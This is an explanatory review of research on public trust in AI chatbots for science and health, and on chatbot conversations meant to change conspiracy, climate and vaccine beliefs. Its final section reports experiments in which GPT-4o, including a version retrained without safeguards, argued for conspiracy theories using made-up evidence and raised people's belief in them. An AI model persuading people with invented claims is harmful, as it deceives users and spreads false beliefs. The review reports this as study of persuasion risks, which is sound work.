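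Bastian Kremer, who leads the Barometer and co-wrote the 2023 analysis, told Resch-Esser that AI seems to act mainly as a translator that people can always ask. In an interview with Schröder (2026), *„Ein gesundes Misstrauen ist angebracht“*, the communication researcher Constanze Rossmann found it reassuring that people know they shouldn't fully trust chatbots, but added that this doesn't seem to stop people from using them.

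Figures for use vary widely between surveys. Bitkom's *8 von 10 suchen bei Krankheit oder Beschwerden Rat im Netz* (2026), a press release from Germany's digital industry association, came out within a week of the Barometer and reports that 70% take health advice from AI. Sampling error can't explain a gap that large, but different questions might. Someone who once asked a chatbot about a rash could answer yes to "Have you ever asked AI about your health?" and still leave AI off a list of their usual sources.

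In a June 2026 poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 29% of US adults said they turned to AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, and 31% said the same of social media (KFF, 2026). The chatbot figure is close to the German survey's 25% or 28%, but that survey did not set a monthly threshold, so the match may be a coincidence. In the KFF poll, adults with lower incomes were more likely to give cost and difficulty in getting care as reasons for using chatbots.

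dpa-AFX's *KFF Poll Finds AI Health Chatbot Users More Likely To Believe Vaccine Myths* (2026) reports another KFF finding, that adults who regularly use chatbots for health advice are more likely to believe false claims about vaccines. Chatbots may not have caused those beliefs. People who already doubt vaccines may prefer to ask a chatbot instead of a doctor who will disagree with them, and people who can't afford a doctor may hear more rumours and ask more chatbots.

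Surveys outside Germany and on topics other than health also find low trust. The University of Zurich's *Half of Swiss Population Wary When AI Reports on Science* (2025) found widespread caution in Switzerland. According to the news service idw, the survey had 1,548 participants, but only a random half of them answered the questions about AI. Ipsos (2026) summarized its German findings on AI in general by saying that a majority uses it but doesn't trust it.

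### AI answers in search results

Many people now get AI answers without choosing to, because search engines place them above the links. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) is based on a survey in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. On average, 54% of respondents said they had seen an AI-generated answer to one of their searches in the past week, ranging from 29% in France to 70% in Argentina.

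Of the people who see these search answers, 50% say they trust them. That is much higher than the 17% in the German survey, but the questions were very different. The German survey, in 2023, asked everyone about scientific content, including people who had never used ChatGPT. The Reuters Institute asked only people who had seen search answers, and its question covered any subject. When the institute asked everyone about particular products, average trust was 29% for ChatGPT and 18% for Google's Gemini. Even so, more people trusted ChatGPT than distrusted it in all of the six countries except Britain.

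One third of those who see AI answers say they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% say they rarely or never do. Younger people are more likely to click. Clicking through matters for science because an answer such as "beetroot juice lowers blood pressure" may link to a trial of 90 people over 60, and only those who click will find that out. Many respondents said they were more careful about subjects like health and checked AI's answers against traditional sources. These are self-reports, and people probably remember the times they checked better than the times they didn't.

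### A disclaimer about the chatbot's data

Chatbots often come with a warning. In January 2026, ChatGPT's was "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Consider checking important information." In the first of two experiments in *AI talking science*, Greussing, Hendriks and colleagues tested whether a warning like this makes people more critical.

In October 2023, 508 German adults imagined that a friend wanted advice about buying a sunscreen with nanoparticles, tiny grains of minerals such as zinc oxide that block ultraviolet light. They then read a finished conversation in which an invented chatbot, ChatAI, gave a user correct information about the particles and their possible risks. Half of them, chosen at random, first saw a disclaimer that ChatAI's data sources were unknown and might be of poor quality. All participants rated how trustworthy and objective the chatbot was and how credible its information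 was on seven-point scales.

Greussing and colleagues report effects as Cohen's f. With two groups of equal size, this is half of Cohen's d:

f = d / 2

Before the experiment, the team decided to ignore any effect smaller than f = 0.15, or d = 0.3. The disclaimer's effects on trustworthiness (f = 0.07) and credibility (f = 0.06) were well below that threshold and not statistically significant. The disclaimer lowered perceived objectivity by a statistically significant amount, but this effect (f = 0.10) was also below the threshold, so the team rejected that hypothesis too. The experiment had a 92% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.3, so a large effect is unlikely, but the disclaimer may have had a small one.

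What people thought of chatbots in general mattered far more. An f can be converted into the share of variation that a factor explains, once the other factors in the analysis have been taken out:

share explained = f² / (1 + f²)

Attitudes towards chatbots had an effect size of f = 0.55, which means they explain about 23% of the variation in trustworthiness ratings (0.3025 / 1.3025). The disclaimer explains about 0.5%. But participants reported their attitudes after reading the conversation, so part of the 23% may be there because a good answer from ChatAI improved their opinion of chatbots.

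The disclaimer may have failed because people didn't take it in. When later asked what they had learned about the data sources, 55% of participants answered incorrectly. Excluding them still produced no significant effect, but the remaining participants, about 230, were too few to detect a small one. Greussing and colleagues suggest two further reasons. The information may have agreed with what people already believed, and the warning was very general. A note such as "ChatAI gives no source for its claim about skin absorption" might have worked better because it gives the reader something to check.

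It's also unclear whether the disclaimer should have lowered trust here, since ChatAI's answer was correct and a reader who trusted it less would have been worse off. A useful disclaimer would lower trust in wrong answers more than in right ones, and a study would need to include wrong answers to test that.

### The same advice from a professor and a chatbot

In February 2024, Greussing and colleagues ran a second experiment with 1,059 new participants. Half read the sunscreen advice as a conversation with ChatAI. The other half read the same information from "Prof. Dr. J. Schmidt", a scientist answering questions on a site called Science Chat. In each half, some people saw the text all at once under headings, and others watched it appear bit by bit with typing indicators, as in a live chat.

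The team expected participants to trust the chatbot more than the scientist. They based this on the machine heuristic, which Lin and Zhang also used to explain their results with AI labels. It predicts that people will see a machine as more objective than a scientist, who has personal opinions and career interests. Instead, participants rated the scientist's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the chatbot's at 5.11, a medium-sized difference (about d = 0.50). The gap in the credibility of the information was smaller, at 5.38 against 4.96 (about d = 0.32), apparently because people judged the information partly on the text itself, which was the same for both sources.

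Participants also rated the scientist as more objective, and in the team's statistical model this accounted for most of the difference in trustworthiness and all of the difference in credibility. This explanation is plausible, but ratings of objectivity and trustworthiness were so closely related that people may have been giving their general impression of the source each time. A better test would vary perceived objectivity directly, for instance by telling some participants that a sunscreen company pays Professor Schmidt.

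The advice ended with a recommendation to use sunscreen with nanoparticles, and Greussing and colleagues think this may have helped the scientist. People may accept facts from a machine but want a person's judgement about what to do.

People found both sources more objective, trustworthy and credible when typing indicators were shown and the text appeared gradually, although the team had predicted that a live chat would make either source seem less objective. This is a little worrying because most chatbots present their answers this way, and the effect has nothing to do with the content. *Exploring Engagement With Complex Information* (Taddicken, Greussing and colleagues, 2026) describes two German experiments by Silva Luna and colleagues on AI as a science communicator, which also suggest that presentation matters. Trust rose modestly with machine-like design in articles and, indirectly,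 with human-like design in conversations.

The sunscreen experiment had no group that saw the advice without a named source, so it can't show whether naming the chatbot lowered trust or the professor's title raised it, as a scientist's name did for the posts about pigs. According to Greussing and colleagues, a 2025 vaccination study by Beckmann and colleagues had people rate arguments that carried an AI label, a medical expert's label or no label. People rated the AI-labelled arguments as lower in quality than both of the others, so the expert's reputation can't explain the whole gap between the AI and expert labels.

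The chatbot's score of 5.11 matters as much as the gap, because it is more than a point above the middle of the scale, even though 46% of the Barometer's respondents had said six months earlier that they didn't trust programs like ChatGPT with scientific content. The online panel was probably more comfortable with technology than people who answer a landline. The tasks also differed, and it is harder to distrust a clear, polite and correct answer about sunscreen that you have just read than "programs such as ChatGPT" in the abstract.

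### Following a chatbot over an expert

Nobody in the sunscreen experiments had to act on the advice. Trust ratings record what people think of a source, while reliance is whether its advice changes what they do. One common way to measure reliance is to ask for an answer before and after the advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

Suppose Joan, the invented reader with high blood pressure, guesses that beetroot juice lowers systolic pressure by ten points. A chatbot tells her it's four, and she changes her estimate to seven. Her weight of advice is (7 − 10) / (4 − 10) = 0.5, so she moved halfway to the chatbot's figure. She might still say on a survey that she doesn't trust chatbots.

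*When ignorance induces reliance* (Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari, 2026) examines how people change their health decisions in response to generative AI, focusing on what they know about how it produces its answers and how far those answers count as knowledge. According to Sobkowicz's summary of the paper's two studies, people who understood AI less were "markedly more likely" to revise their decisions to match its output, often against the stated views of experts or reliable sources.

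This matters more for public health than a half-point difference in trust ratings, because people who follow a chatbot over a doctor can be harmed. However, Sobkowicz doesn't give the size of the difference, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people's understanding of AI. People who know little about AI may also know less about health, have less education or feel less sure of their first answer, and any of these could make them more willing to change it. If so, teaching them how language models work might make little difference.

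Changing one's mind to agree with a chatbot helps when the first decision was wrong and the chatbot was right. The finding is worrying because people with less understanding moved towards the AI even when better sources disagreed with it.

Related studies suggest that many users lack this understanding. Taddicken and colleagues summarise surveys in Germany and Israel, in which the people who used AI for complex information mostly saw large benefits in it but knew little about how reliable its knowledge was. They also describe an American survey by Zhang and Sreepada that linked emotional attachment to AI with trust, and trust with reliance. The link was stronger among people who knew less about AI and, oddly, among those who saw more risk in it.

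In the first sunscreen experiment, people who felt they knew more about chatbots, or who used them more often, trusted ChatAI slightly or moderately more. Greussing and colleagues had predicted that both groups would be more critical of it. This result is the opposite of the one about reliance, perhaps because feeling familiar with chatbots is different from knowing how they work.

### Why people use what they say they distrust

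Part of the puzzle disappears once we remember that a survey average mixes users with everybody else. Suppose that 25% of people use AI for science, that half of these users trust it, and that only 6% of non-users do:

share who trust AI = 0.25 × 0.50 + 0.75 × 0.06 = 0.17

That gives the same 17% that Schäfer and colleagues found, even though users in this invented population are quite trusting. The real data fit this idea fairly well. Frequent users rated ChatAI as more trustworthy, and young people in Germany trust AI more and are more likely to ask it about health. But the idea can't fully explain the data, because half of the people who see AI search answers don't say they trust them.

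Convenience explains more. A person can think that a doctor is right more often than a chatbot and still have good reason to ask the chatbot first. Suppose Joan wants to know whether beetroot juice is worth trying. A right answer is worth 10 points to her and a wrong one costs her 10. She thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time and her doctor 98%, but seeing the doctor means a wait and a bus ride, which cost her 5 points:

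chatbot = 0.80 × 10 − 0.20 × 10 = 6

doctor = 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 10 − 5 = 4.6

So she asks the chatbot, although she trusts the doctor more. But if her question is whether to stop taking her tablets, a wrong answer could lose her 100 points. The chatbot's value then falls to −12 and the doctor's only to 2.8, so she should take the bus to the doctor.

The reasons people give support this explanation well. In the 2026 Barometer, users valued AI for access and clarity but rarely for trustworthiness, and in the KFF poll people with less money cited cost and access. The Reuters Institute's respondents also said they were more careful with health topics. People can be wrong about their own reasons, but these come from different countries and agree.

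The calculation assumes that Joan decides whether to rely on AI, but she may not when she uses a search engine. Nagels pointed out to Resch-Esser that people now get an AI answer among their first results whenever they search. Someone who distrusts AI may still read the answer, find it reasonable and close the page. The Reuters Institute's figures on clicking are consistent with this, but they don't show that people who distrust the answers believe or act on them.

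Trust ratings may also be a poor guide to what people do. Greussing and colleagues cite research by Leib and colleagues suggesting that people follow advice from AI as readily as advice from humans. Similarly, people who knew from a label that AI had written an argument still changed their opinions. If this holds for science, Professor Schmidt's half-point advantage in trust might make no difference when people choose a sunscreen. That experiment can't show whether it would, because nobody in it had to choose one.

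The remaining possibility is that people distrust chatbots in general but don't know how to act on this during a conversation. Technion's *Who says that's true?* describes a study by Dabran-Zivan, Klein-Avraham and Baram-Tsabari in which every participant talked to a chatbot. Almost nobody challenged it, asked for evidence or tried to find out why it had chosen its sources. Some participants may have had no doubts. But a person who knows only that "AI makes mistakes" can't tell which sentence is wrong, and the disclaimers in today's chatbots are no more specific. Asking "How many people were in that study, and how old were they?" would at least give Joan something to compare with the paper.

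## AI conversations with people who doubt climate science or vaccines

People doubt climate science or vaccines for many different reasons, and a leaflet can address only those its writer thought of. A chatbot can ask for a person's own reason and reply to it. Researchers have used randomised experiments to test whether such conversations change people's beliefs. A few also checked whether the change lasts or whether people act differently afterwards.

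### How the method works

The method comes from work on conspiracy theories by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*. Applied to climate change, it could go like this:

1. The participant describes a doubt and the reasons for it, such as "The climate has always changed, so why blame us?"
2. A language model turns this into a single statement ("Recent climate change is mostly natural"). The participant rates it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true).
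3. Chance decides whether the participant discusses the doubt with the model or has a control conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs.
4. The model, which has the participant's reasons and an instruction to persuade, replies for about three rounds. It might explain that past changes had causes such as the Sun, and that the Sun has not grown brighter in recent decades while the planet has warmed.
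5. The participant rates the same statement again straight afterwards and, in some studies, weeks later.

In the 2024 study, 2,190 Americans who believed in a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo. Science Media Centre's *Using chatbots to reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that their belief fell by 20% on average and that the reduction lasted at least two months. Fact-checkers found that 99% of a sample of the model's claims were true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) found that the same method can also spread falsehoods.

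The control conversation matters because researchers only include people who start with a fairly high rating. Some of them will have picked an unusually high number that day and would choose a lower one next time without hearing any argument. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) report a new experiment with 903 Americans. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the tailored conversation and by 1.4 after the control one:

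effect = 14.6 − 1.4 = 13.2 points

The effect was large (d of about 0.9), but the average rating after the tailored conversation was 66, so the typical participant still leaned towards the theory. Among people who began above the midpoint, 23% ended below it, compared with 1.5% in the control group.

### Two climate studies

In *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) asked people for their main reservation about climate change, and 1,947 gave one. The most common was that climate change has natural causes (15%). Another 10% felt overwhelmed by the problem, and 8% worried about the economic effects of climate policies.

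They were then randomly assigned to three groups. One discussed the reservation with a language model, another had an unrelated conversation, and the third had the unrelated conversation and then read a statement about the scientific consensus, a standard tool of climate communication.

The tailored conversation made people substantially less sure of their reservations, while the consensus statement had no significant effect. This makes sense, because someone who worries about the cost of climate policy learns nothing about that cost from hearing that scientists agree on what causes warming. Both treatments slightly improved general attitudes to climate action. The conversation had a larger effect, particularly on people's willingness to make sacrifices and their donations to a climate charity. It also worked on Republicans, though less well than on Democrats and independents. About 35% to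 40% of the effect remained after a month.

A team at the University of Queensland got weaker results. Hornsey and colleagues (2025), in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, ran two experiments in which climate sceptics had short conversations with ChatGPT. In the first, with 949 people, confidence in their own sceptical views fell slightly, and their intentions to act in environmentally friendly ways rose slightly. The second, with 333 people, found similar effects plus modest improvements in general climate scepticism and support for climate policy. The effect on scepticism did not last, and six rounds of conversation worked no better than three. The team concluded that chatbots are "no silver bullet", according to Scimex's *Can ChatGPT turn a climate change sceptic around?*

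| | Czarnek and colleagues | Hornsey and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,947 people with any reservation | 949 and 333 climate sceptics |
| Comparison | Unrelated conversation, with or without a consensus statement | Press release about a climate science report |
| Conviction in own view | Substantial fall | Small fall |
| General climate views | Small improvement | Small improvement; scepticism fell in only one experiment |
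| Later | 35–40% of the effect left after one month | None left after two weeks |

*Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) discusses both studies and is the source for the comparison groups and the two-week figure.

### Why the climate results differ

The two studies' results are more similar than their conclusions suggest. In both, people became less sure of the specific view they had stated, but their general attitudes changed only slightly. For example, a person can stop believing that the Sun is causing global warming and still think scientists exaggerate the danger.

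The participants also differed. People who feel overwhelmed by climate change probably accept the science already, so a few encouraging facts may be enough. Hornsey and colleagues recruited only sceptics, who are harder to persuade. *Can ChatGPT Change Your Mind?* (Goel, 2025) describes an experiment on false political beliefs that is consistent with this. Conversations with ChatGPT made people less certain of most of these beliefs, but did not consistently reduce their certainty in false beliefs about the causes of climate change or the safety of COVID-19 vaccines.

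Hornsey and colleagues also made a tougher comparison, between the chatbot group and people who read a press release about climate science. If reading the press release makes people slightly less sceptical, which a chat about pets can't do, the gap between the two groups will be smaller than the conversation's full effect.

Neither of these differences explains why one effect lasted a month and the other had gone in two weeks. The size of the studies might. A common rule of thumb for how many people an experiment needs is:

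people per group ≈ 16 / d²

If a conversation has an immediate effect of d = 0.3 and 36% of it persists, the remaining effect is about 0.11. Researchers would need about 1,400 people in each group to detect that reliably. Even the larger Queensland experiment, with 949 people in total, would have been too small to reliably distinguish an effect that had shrunk by two thirds from one that had vanished.

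AI conversations about politically disputed subjects may typically lose more than half their effect within a month. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, found that 36% to 42% of the effect of conversations about British political issues remained after a month. Reductions in conspiracy beliefs, by contrast, lasted for two months with hardly any change. One possible reason is that people hear arguments about climate policy or taxes every week, but few hear new arguments about the Moon landings.

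### Vaccine trials

Vaccination is a harder test because researchers can check what people do as well as what they say. The best trials concern human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancer. Children usually get the vaccine in early adolescence, so their parents decide.

*Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (Sehgal, Rai and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with official health material. The participants were 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada whose child had not had the vaccine, or who weren't sure. On average, they put the chance of vaccinating the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

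About a week later, some parents spent at least three minutes talking with a GPT-4o chatbot that had been given their main reason for not vaccinating. The chatbot replied either in its usual style or in at most three sentences. Other parents spent at least three minutes reading a text of about 600 words from their country's health authority, and a control group saw nothing.

| Intention to vaccinate, compared with the control group | Straight after | 15 days | 45 days |
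|---|---|---|---|
| Official health material | d = 0.53 | Higher | d = 0.17 |
| Chatbot, usual style | d = 0.48 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Chatbot, short replies | d = 0.33 | Higher | No significant difference |

An ordinary leaflet did at least as well as a chatbot that had been given each parent's main concern, and the leaflet's effect lasted longer. None of the three interventions increased the number of parents who said their child had been vaccinated. The trial recruited fewer people than planned, so it could have missed small effects. Also, 45 days is a short time to arrange a vaccination.

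The chatbot groups also had more dropouts. In each, more than 30 parents started the session but never gave a rating, compared with nine in the leaflet group. Sehgal and colleagues estimated the missing answers statistically, which helps with the analysis, but a health service would still have the problem of patients leaving the chat early.

Another American trial, *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent*, tested GPT-4 Turbo. Sehgal and colleagues report that the chatbot did more to raise parents' intent to vaccinate than a brochure from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. But parents spent much longer with the chatbot, which could explain part of its advantage. The researchers also measured intent in the same session.

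*A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in China that measured vaccination itself. The trial randomly assigned 180 school classes, with 2,671 parents in the final analysis. For two weeks, parents in half of the classes could use a GPT-4 chatbot that drew its answers from a database public health experts had checked. The other parents got only the usual local vaccine promotion.

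By the end, 7.1% of parents in the chatbot group had vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8% in the other group. Most of these were bookings, which parents reported themselves. Official records confirmed 17 vaccinations in the chatbot group and one in the control group. To see what that means in practice, divide 1 by the difference between the two rates:

parents per extra vaccination or booking = 1 / (0.071 − 0.018) ≈ 19

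For actual vaccinations, the figure is about 81. The chatbot could still be worthwhile, since it costs little per parent and the median session lasted under three minutes. A shortage of the most popular vaccine, which families had to pay for themselves, probably limited vaccinations.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have worked by changing parents' minds about the vaccine. Their willingness to vaccinate fell slightly in both groups, and neither willingness nor confidence in the vaccine differed significantly between the groups. Parents in the chatbot group learned a little more, gaining 0.7 points on a ten-point test of knowledge and rumours, and 49% consulted a health professional, compared with 18% in the other group. Over 70% of parents had been willing to vaccinate from the start, and many asked the chatbot about prices, appointments and availability, so it may mainly have helped willing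 parents arrange vaccination. The chatbot group also got a link to the chatbot every four days, and a plain reminder might have had some of the same effect.

In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had 149 university students use ChatGPT to evaluate information about flu vaccination and climate change. Afterwards, the students had fewer misconceptions about the flu vaccine and supported vaccination more. Their misconceptions about climate change did not change, possibly because they had few to begin with, but their support for climate action rose. The study compared students' answers before and after using ChatGPT, so some of the changes could come from answering the same questions twice. University students are also a poor guide to how committed sceptics would respond.

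### The role of facts

*Just the Facts* also includes an experiment with 1,290 people who believed in conspiracy theories. The experiment changed one part of the method at a time, since a part probably matters if the effect shrinks without it.

| Change to the conversation | Average fall in belief, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform people, not persuade them | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
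| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Conversation presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the model used stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think of the victims of 9/11. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

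That version removed facts, sources and logical argument together, so it can't show which of them people need. It also added stories, which might have irritated some participants. When Costello and colleagues compared individual conversations, beliefs weakened more where the AI relied more on evidence and sources, while the amount of storytelling made no clear difference. Participants who changed their minds mostly mentioned facts and logic when asked why.

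A large number of facts doesn't seem necessary. The shorter conversations contained about a third fewer claims and worked just as well.

The evidence above concerns conspiracy theories, and facts may matter less for getting people to act. Remshard and colleagues tested chatbots on 1,201 Americans who were already concerned about climate change but often misjudged which actions reduce emissions most. People who used a chatbot with accurate emissions data and personalised advice ranked the actions slightly better than people who got no help, but not significantly better than people who searched the web. The chatbot raised their intentions to take high-impact actions more than a web search did (d = 0.22). Better knowledge of the rankings did not explain that increase, so the chatbot must have motivated people in some other way.

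### Does it matter that the source is an AI?

Two experiments provide no evidence that people accept corrections from a chatbot because of the machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are more objective than people. *AI reduces conspiracy beliefs even when presented as a human expert* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 955 people who held a conspiracy belief or another unfounded belief. They all talked to an AI, which the researchers randomly introduced as either an AI tool or a human expert. Their beliefs weakened by similar amounts either way. In Goel's experiment, people changed their beliefs more if they thought they were talking to a human expert, while the ChatGPT label gave no such advantage.

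Chatbots are less persuasive when they seem politically biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception, such as the idea that trade deficits shrink a country's wealth. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the opposing political side. The strongest warning also showed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from the opposing party.

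Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86:

share of the effect lost = (1.20 − 0.86) / 1.20 = 28%

The warned participants wrote more and argued back more. Nearly three quarters of the effect remained, so perceived neutrality helps but isn't essential.

This doesn't contradict *Just the Facts*, which found that telling people about the AI's purpose made no clear difference. That experiment could only detect changes of about six or seven points or more, so it could easily have missed a 28% loss, which would have been three points. People are also less put off by an AI that admits it wants to persuade them than by one that supposedly belongs to the other party.

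Costello and colleagues combined three experiments and found that trust in AI also had a moderate influence. Each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale added about two points to the fall in belief, but belief still fell by almost 11 points among people with fairly low trust. So the many people who say in surveys that they distrust chatbots can still find their arguments convincing.

The political finding is more worrying for climate science and vaccines than for most conspiracy theories, because both subjects already divide people by party. If politicians persuade their supporters that chatbots are on the other side, a chatbot may lose influence among the people it is supposed to reach.

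### Does tailoring matter?

Tailoring can mean choosing facts that fit a person's doubt, or it can mean going back and forth as the person responds. The back and forth seems to add something, but not much. In the experiment with 903 people, some participants got a single tailored message instead of a conversation, and their belief fell by 11.8 points. After subtracting the control group's 1.4 points from both figures, the message kept most of the effect:

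(11.8 − 1.4) / (14.6 − 1.4) = 0.79

In the British political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a fixed AI-written message. The fixed message therefore had about two thirds of the conversations' effect, which isn't far from 79%.

It's less clear how much the choice of facts matters, because none of these experiments compared a tailored answer with an equally detailed general one. The consensus statement in the first climate study was general, but it also left out most of the participants' concerns. The official HPV material was also general, and it worked as well as the chatbot.

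The difference may be due to how varied people's doubts are. Many parents share the same few worries about HPV vaccination, such as safety and side effects, so one good leaflet can answer most of them. Nobody could write a leaflet for every conspiracy theory, or for every reason to hesitate about climate policy. If that's right, chatbots are most useful to people with unusual doubts, and a health agency should try a good leaflet before building a chatbot.

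### What short-term measures miss

Most of these studies measure belief within minutes of the conversation. Wardle, Brown and Scales argue in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (*Media and Communication*, 2026) that this is too narrow a view of persuasion. They accept that randomised trials are valuable, but a rating straight after a chat doesn't show whether people revise a belief for good, behave differently or change how they look for information. People may also defer to the machine and be no better at judging the next claim. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) supports that last concern, since its conversations lowered belief in misinformation but built no lasting skill at telling true claims from false ones.

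Wardle and colleagues also object that researchers treat the chatbot as if everyone received the same thing. In the 2024 conspiracy study, one short prompt produced about 1.4 million words of conversation, different for each person. People may also have different beliefs about what a chatbot is, such as that it consults all human knowledge or that liberals programmed it. Most experiments don't measure these beliefs, and almost all the experiments take place in English in wealthy countries.

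Wardle and colleagues draw their most original evidence from the transcripts of the 2024 study, particularly those of people who resisted. Several thought the chatbot naively believed whatever official sources told it. Others were furious, including one who wrote, "I'm sick of talking to a pile of wires and electrical impulses." Wardle and colleagues worry that such people may leave believing more strongly than before, or with a lasting dislike of AI, even when the average result looks good.

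Nobody seems to have published a direct reply to the critique, but the conspiracy research answers part of it. The fall in belief lasted two months, so it wasn't just politeness towards the researchers. Costello and colleagues also checked whether their measure of belief had created the effect. Having participants rate the belief before explaining it made no clear difference, nor did leaving their own evidence out of the rated statement.

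Randomised trials can measure the average effect of AI conversations even though each conversation is different, just as they can show whether psychotherapy helps on average even though every course of it is different. Random assignment also stops people's odd ideas about chatbots from creating a false effect. But those ideas can make that average misleading for a country or a party where people see AI differently, as the experiment with political warnings shows.

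Angry replies in a transcript don't prove that a belief grew stronger. Some people's ratings will rise by chance after any conversation, so researchers would have to check whether more people's ratings rose after the tailored chat than after the control chat. Costello and colleagues found that belief fell on average even among the fifth of participants who had been most certain. That makes a widespread backfire unlikely, though belief could still grow stronger in a small group.

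The critique is strongest on behaviour, as the HPV trials show. The chatbot in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues raised parents' stated intentions straight afterwards but didn't increase vaccination. More girls got the vaccine or an appointment with the Chinese chatbot, even though it didn't make parents more willing. Both trials were randomised, so researchers can meet this objection without giving up the method, but they need to follow people for longer and record what they do.

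Some studies are starting to follow people for longer. *Talk2AI* (Carrillo, Taietta and colleagues, 2026) had 770 Italian adults talk to an AI once a week for four weeks about climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each session, it recorded whether their opinions had changed and how firmly they held them.

Even a long study can't show whether sceptics would start such a conversation if nobody paid them. The Wisconsin Energy Institute's *Chats with AI shift attitudes on climate change* describes earlier research in which climate sceptics became more supportive of the scientific consensus after talking to a chatbot, but were disappointed with the conversation. People who dislike their first chat may not start another.

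## AI that argues for false claims

A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory might also be able to talk them into one. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. (An earlier version of the paper had the title *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*.)

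### The same method in both directions

The experiment used the same method that had reduced conspiracy beliefs, except that participants chose a theory they felt unsure about. The team kept only people who rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 out of 100, because committed believers and sceptics differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. The team then randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against the theory. In most versions of the experiment, the AI was allowed to lie.

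One experiment used a GPT-4o model that researchers had retrained to remove its safeguards. Another used the standard GPT-4o, which promoted conspiracy theories just as readily, doing so in 97% of the conversations where it was supposed to. In a third, researchers told the standard model to use only accurate arguments.

| Model | Change in belief when AI argued against the theory | Change when AI argued for it | False claims when arguing for it |
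|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards (1,092 people) | −12.1 | +13.6 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o (814) | −12.9 | +11.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, accurate arguments only (818) | −11.0 | +4.6 | 5.9% |

When the model was allowed to lie, it raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory when it argued for the theory about as much as it lowered belief when it argued against it. The experiment had no control group, but in *Just the Facts* an unrelated chat barely changed belief, so the conversations must explain most of these shifts.

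With the model that had no safeguards, 16% of people who heard the case against their theory changed their belief in it by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The averages don't show this difference. Arguing for a theory made many people take it a little more seriously, while arguing against it led a smaller number to give it up almost completely.

People also liked the AI better when it promoted the conspiracy. In the same experiment, they rated its arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84) and said it told them more that they hadn't heard before (6.15 out of 10, compared with 5.14), which makes sense because people are unlikely to have heard invented evidence before. They also found it more collaborative, probably because they already half believed the theory and the AI was agreeing with them. They thought it was equally unbiased either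 way. Trust in AI rose in both groups, slightly more among the people it had misled.

Believing a theory more didn't seem to make people promote it. When participants wrote mock social media posts about their theory, the AI's arguments against the theory improved the posts a lot, but its arguments for the theory had little effect.

### Correcting the falsehoods

Afterwards, the researchers told everyone who had heard the case for a conspiracy that the AI had misled them. These participants then had a second conversation, in which a model with the full transcript rebutted the false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points among those who had talked to the model without safeguards and by 15.4 among those who had talked to standard GPT-4o, to 5.8 and 3.2 points below where it had started. One participant began 49% sure that the government spreads chemicals from planes to control behaviour. The participant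 was 99% sure after GPT-4o argued for this with made-up evidence, and 10% sure after the correction.

These were ideal conditions for a correction. It came within minutes and addressed the specific claims each person had heard, and the researchers had checked that people understood they had been misled. Someone who picks up a false belief from a chatbot at home may never learn that it is false.

Less thorough corrections are less effective. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile et al., 2025) reports two experiments with 1,223 Americans. Most of them read a misleading ChatGPT article in favour of trickle-down economics, the idea that tax cuts for the rich benefit everybody. The article made people agree more with statements based on that idea, whether its byline named ChatGPT or a person. A 77-word correction reduced the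 effect (d = 0.36) but didn't remove it.

Warning people beforehand that AI can be biased and invent evidence made them trust AI-generated information less. But the warning alone didn't significantly reduce the misleading article's influence, and ChatGPT's usual disclaimer had no effect. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted the article still didn't know enough economics to see what was wrong with it. Only people who got both the warning and the correction gave answers statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had never read the article.

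### Telling the model to use only true facts

Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about 60% but hardly affected its ability to argue against them.

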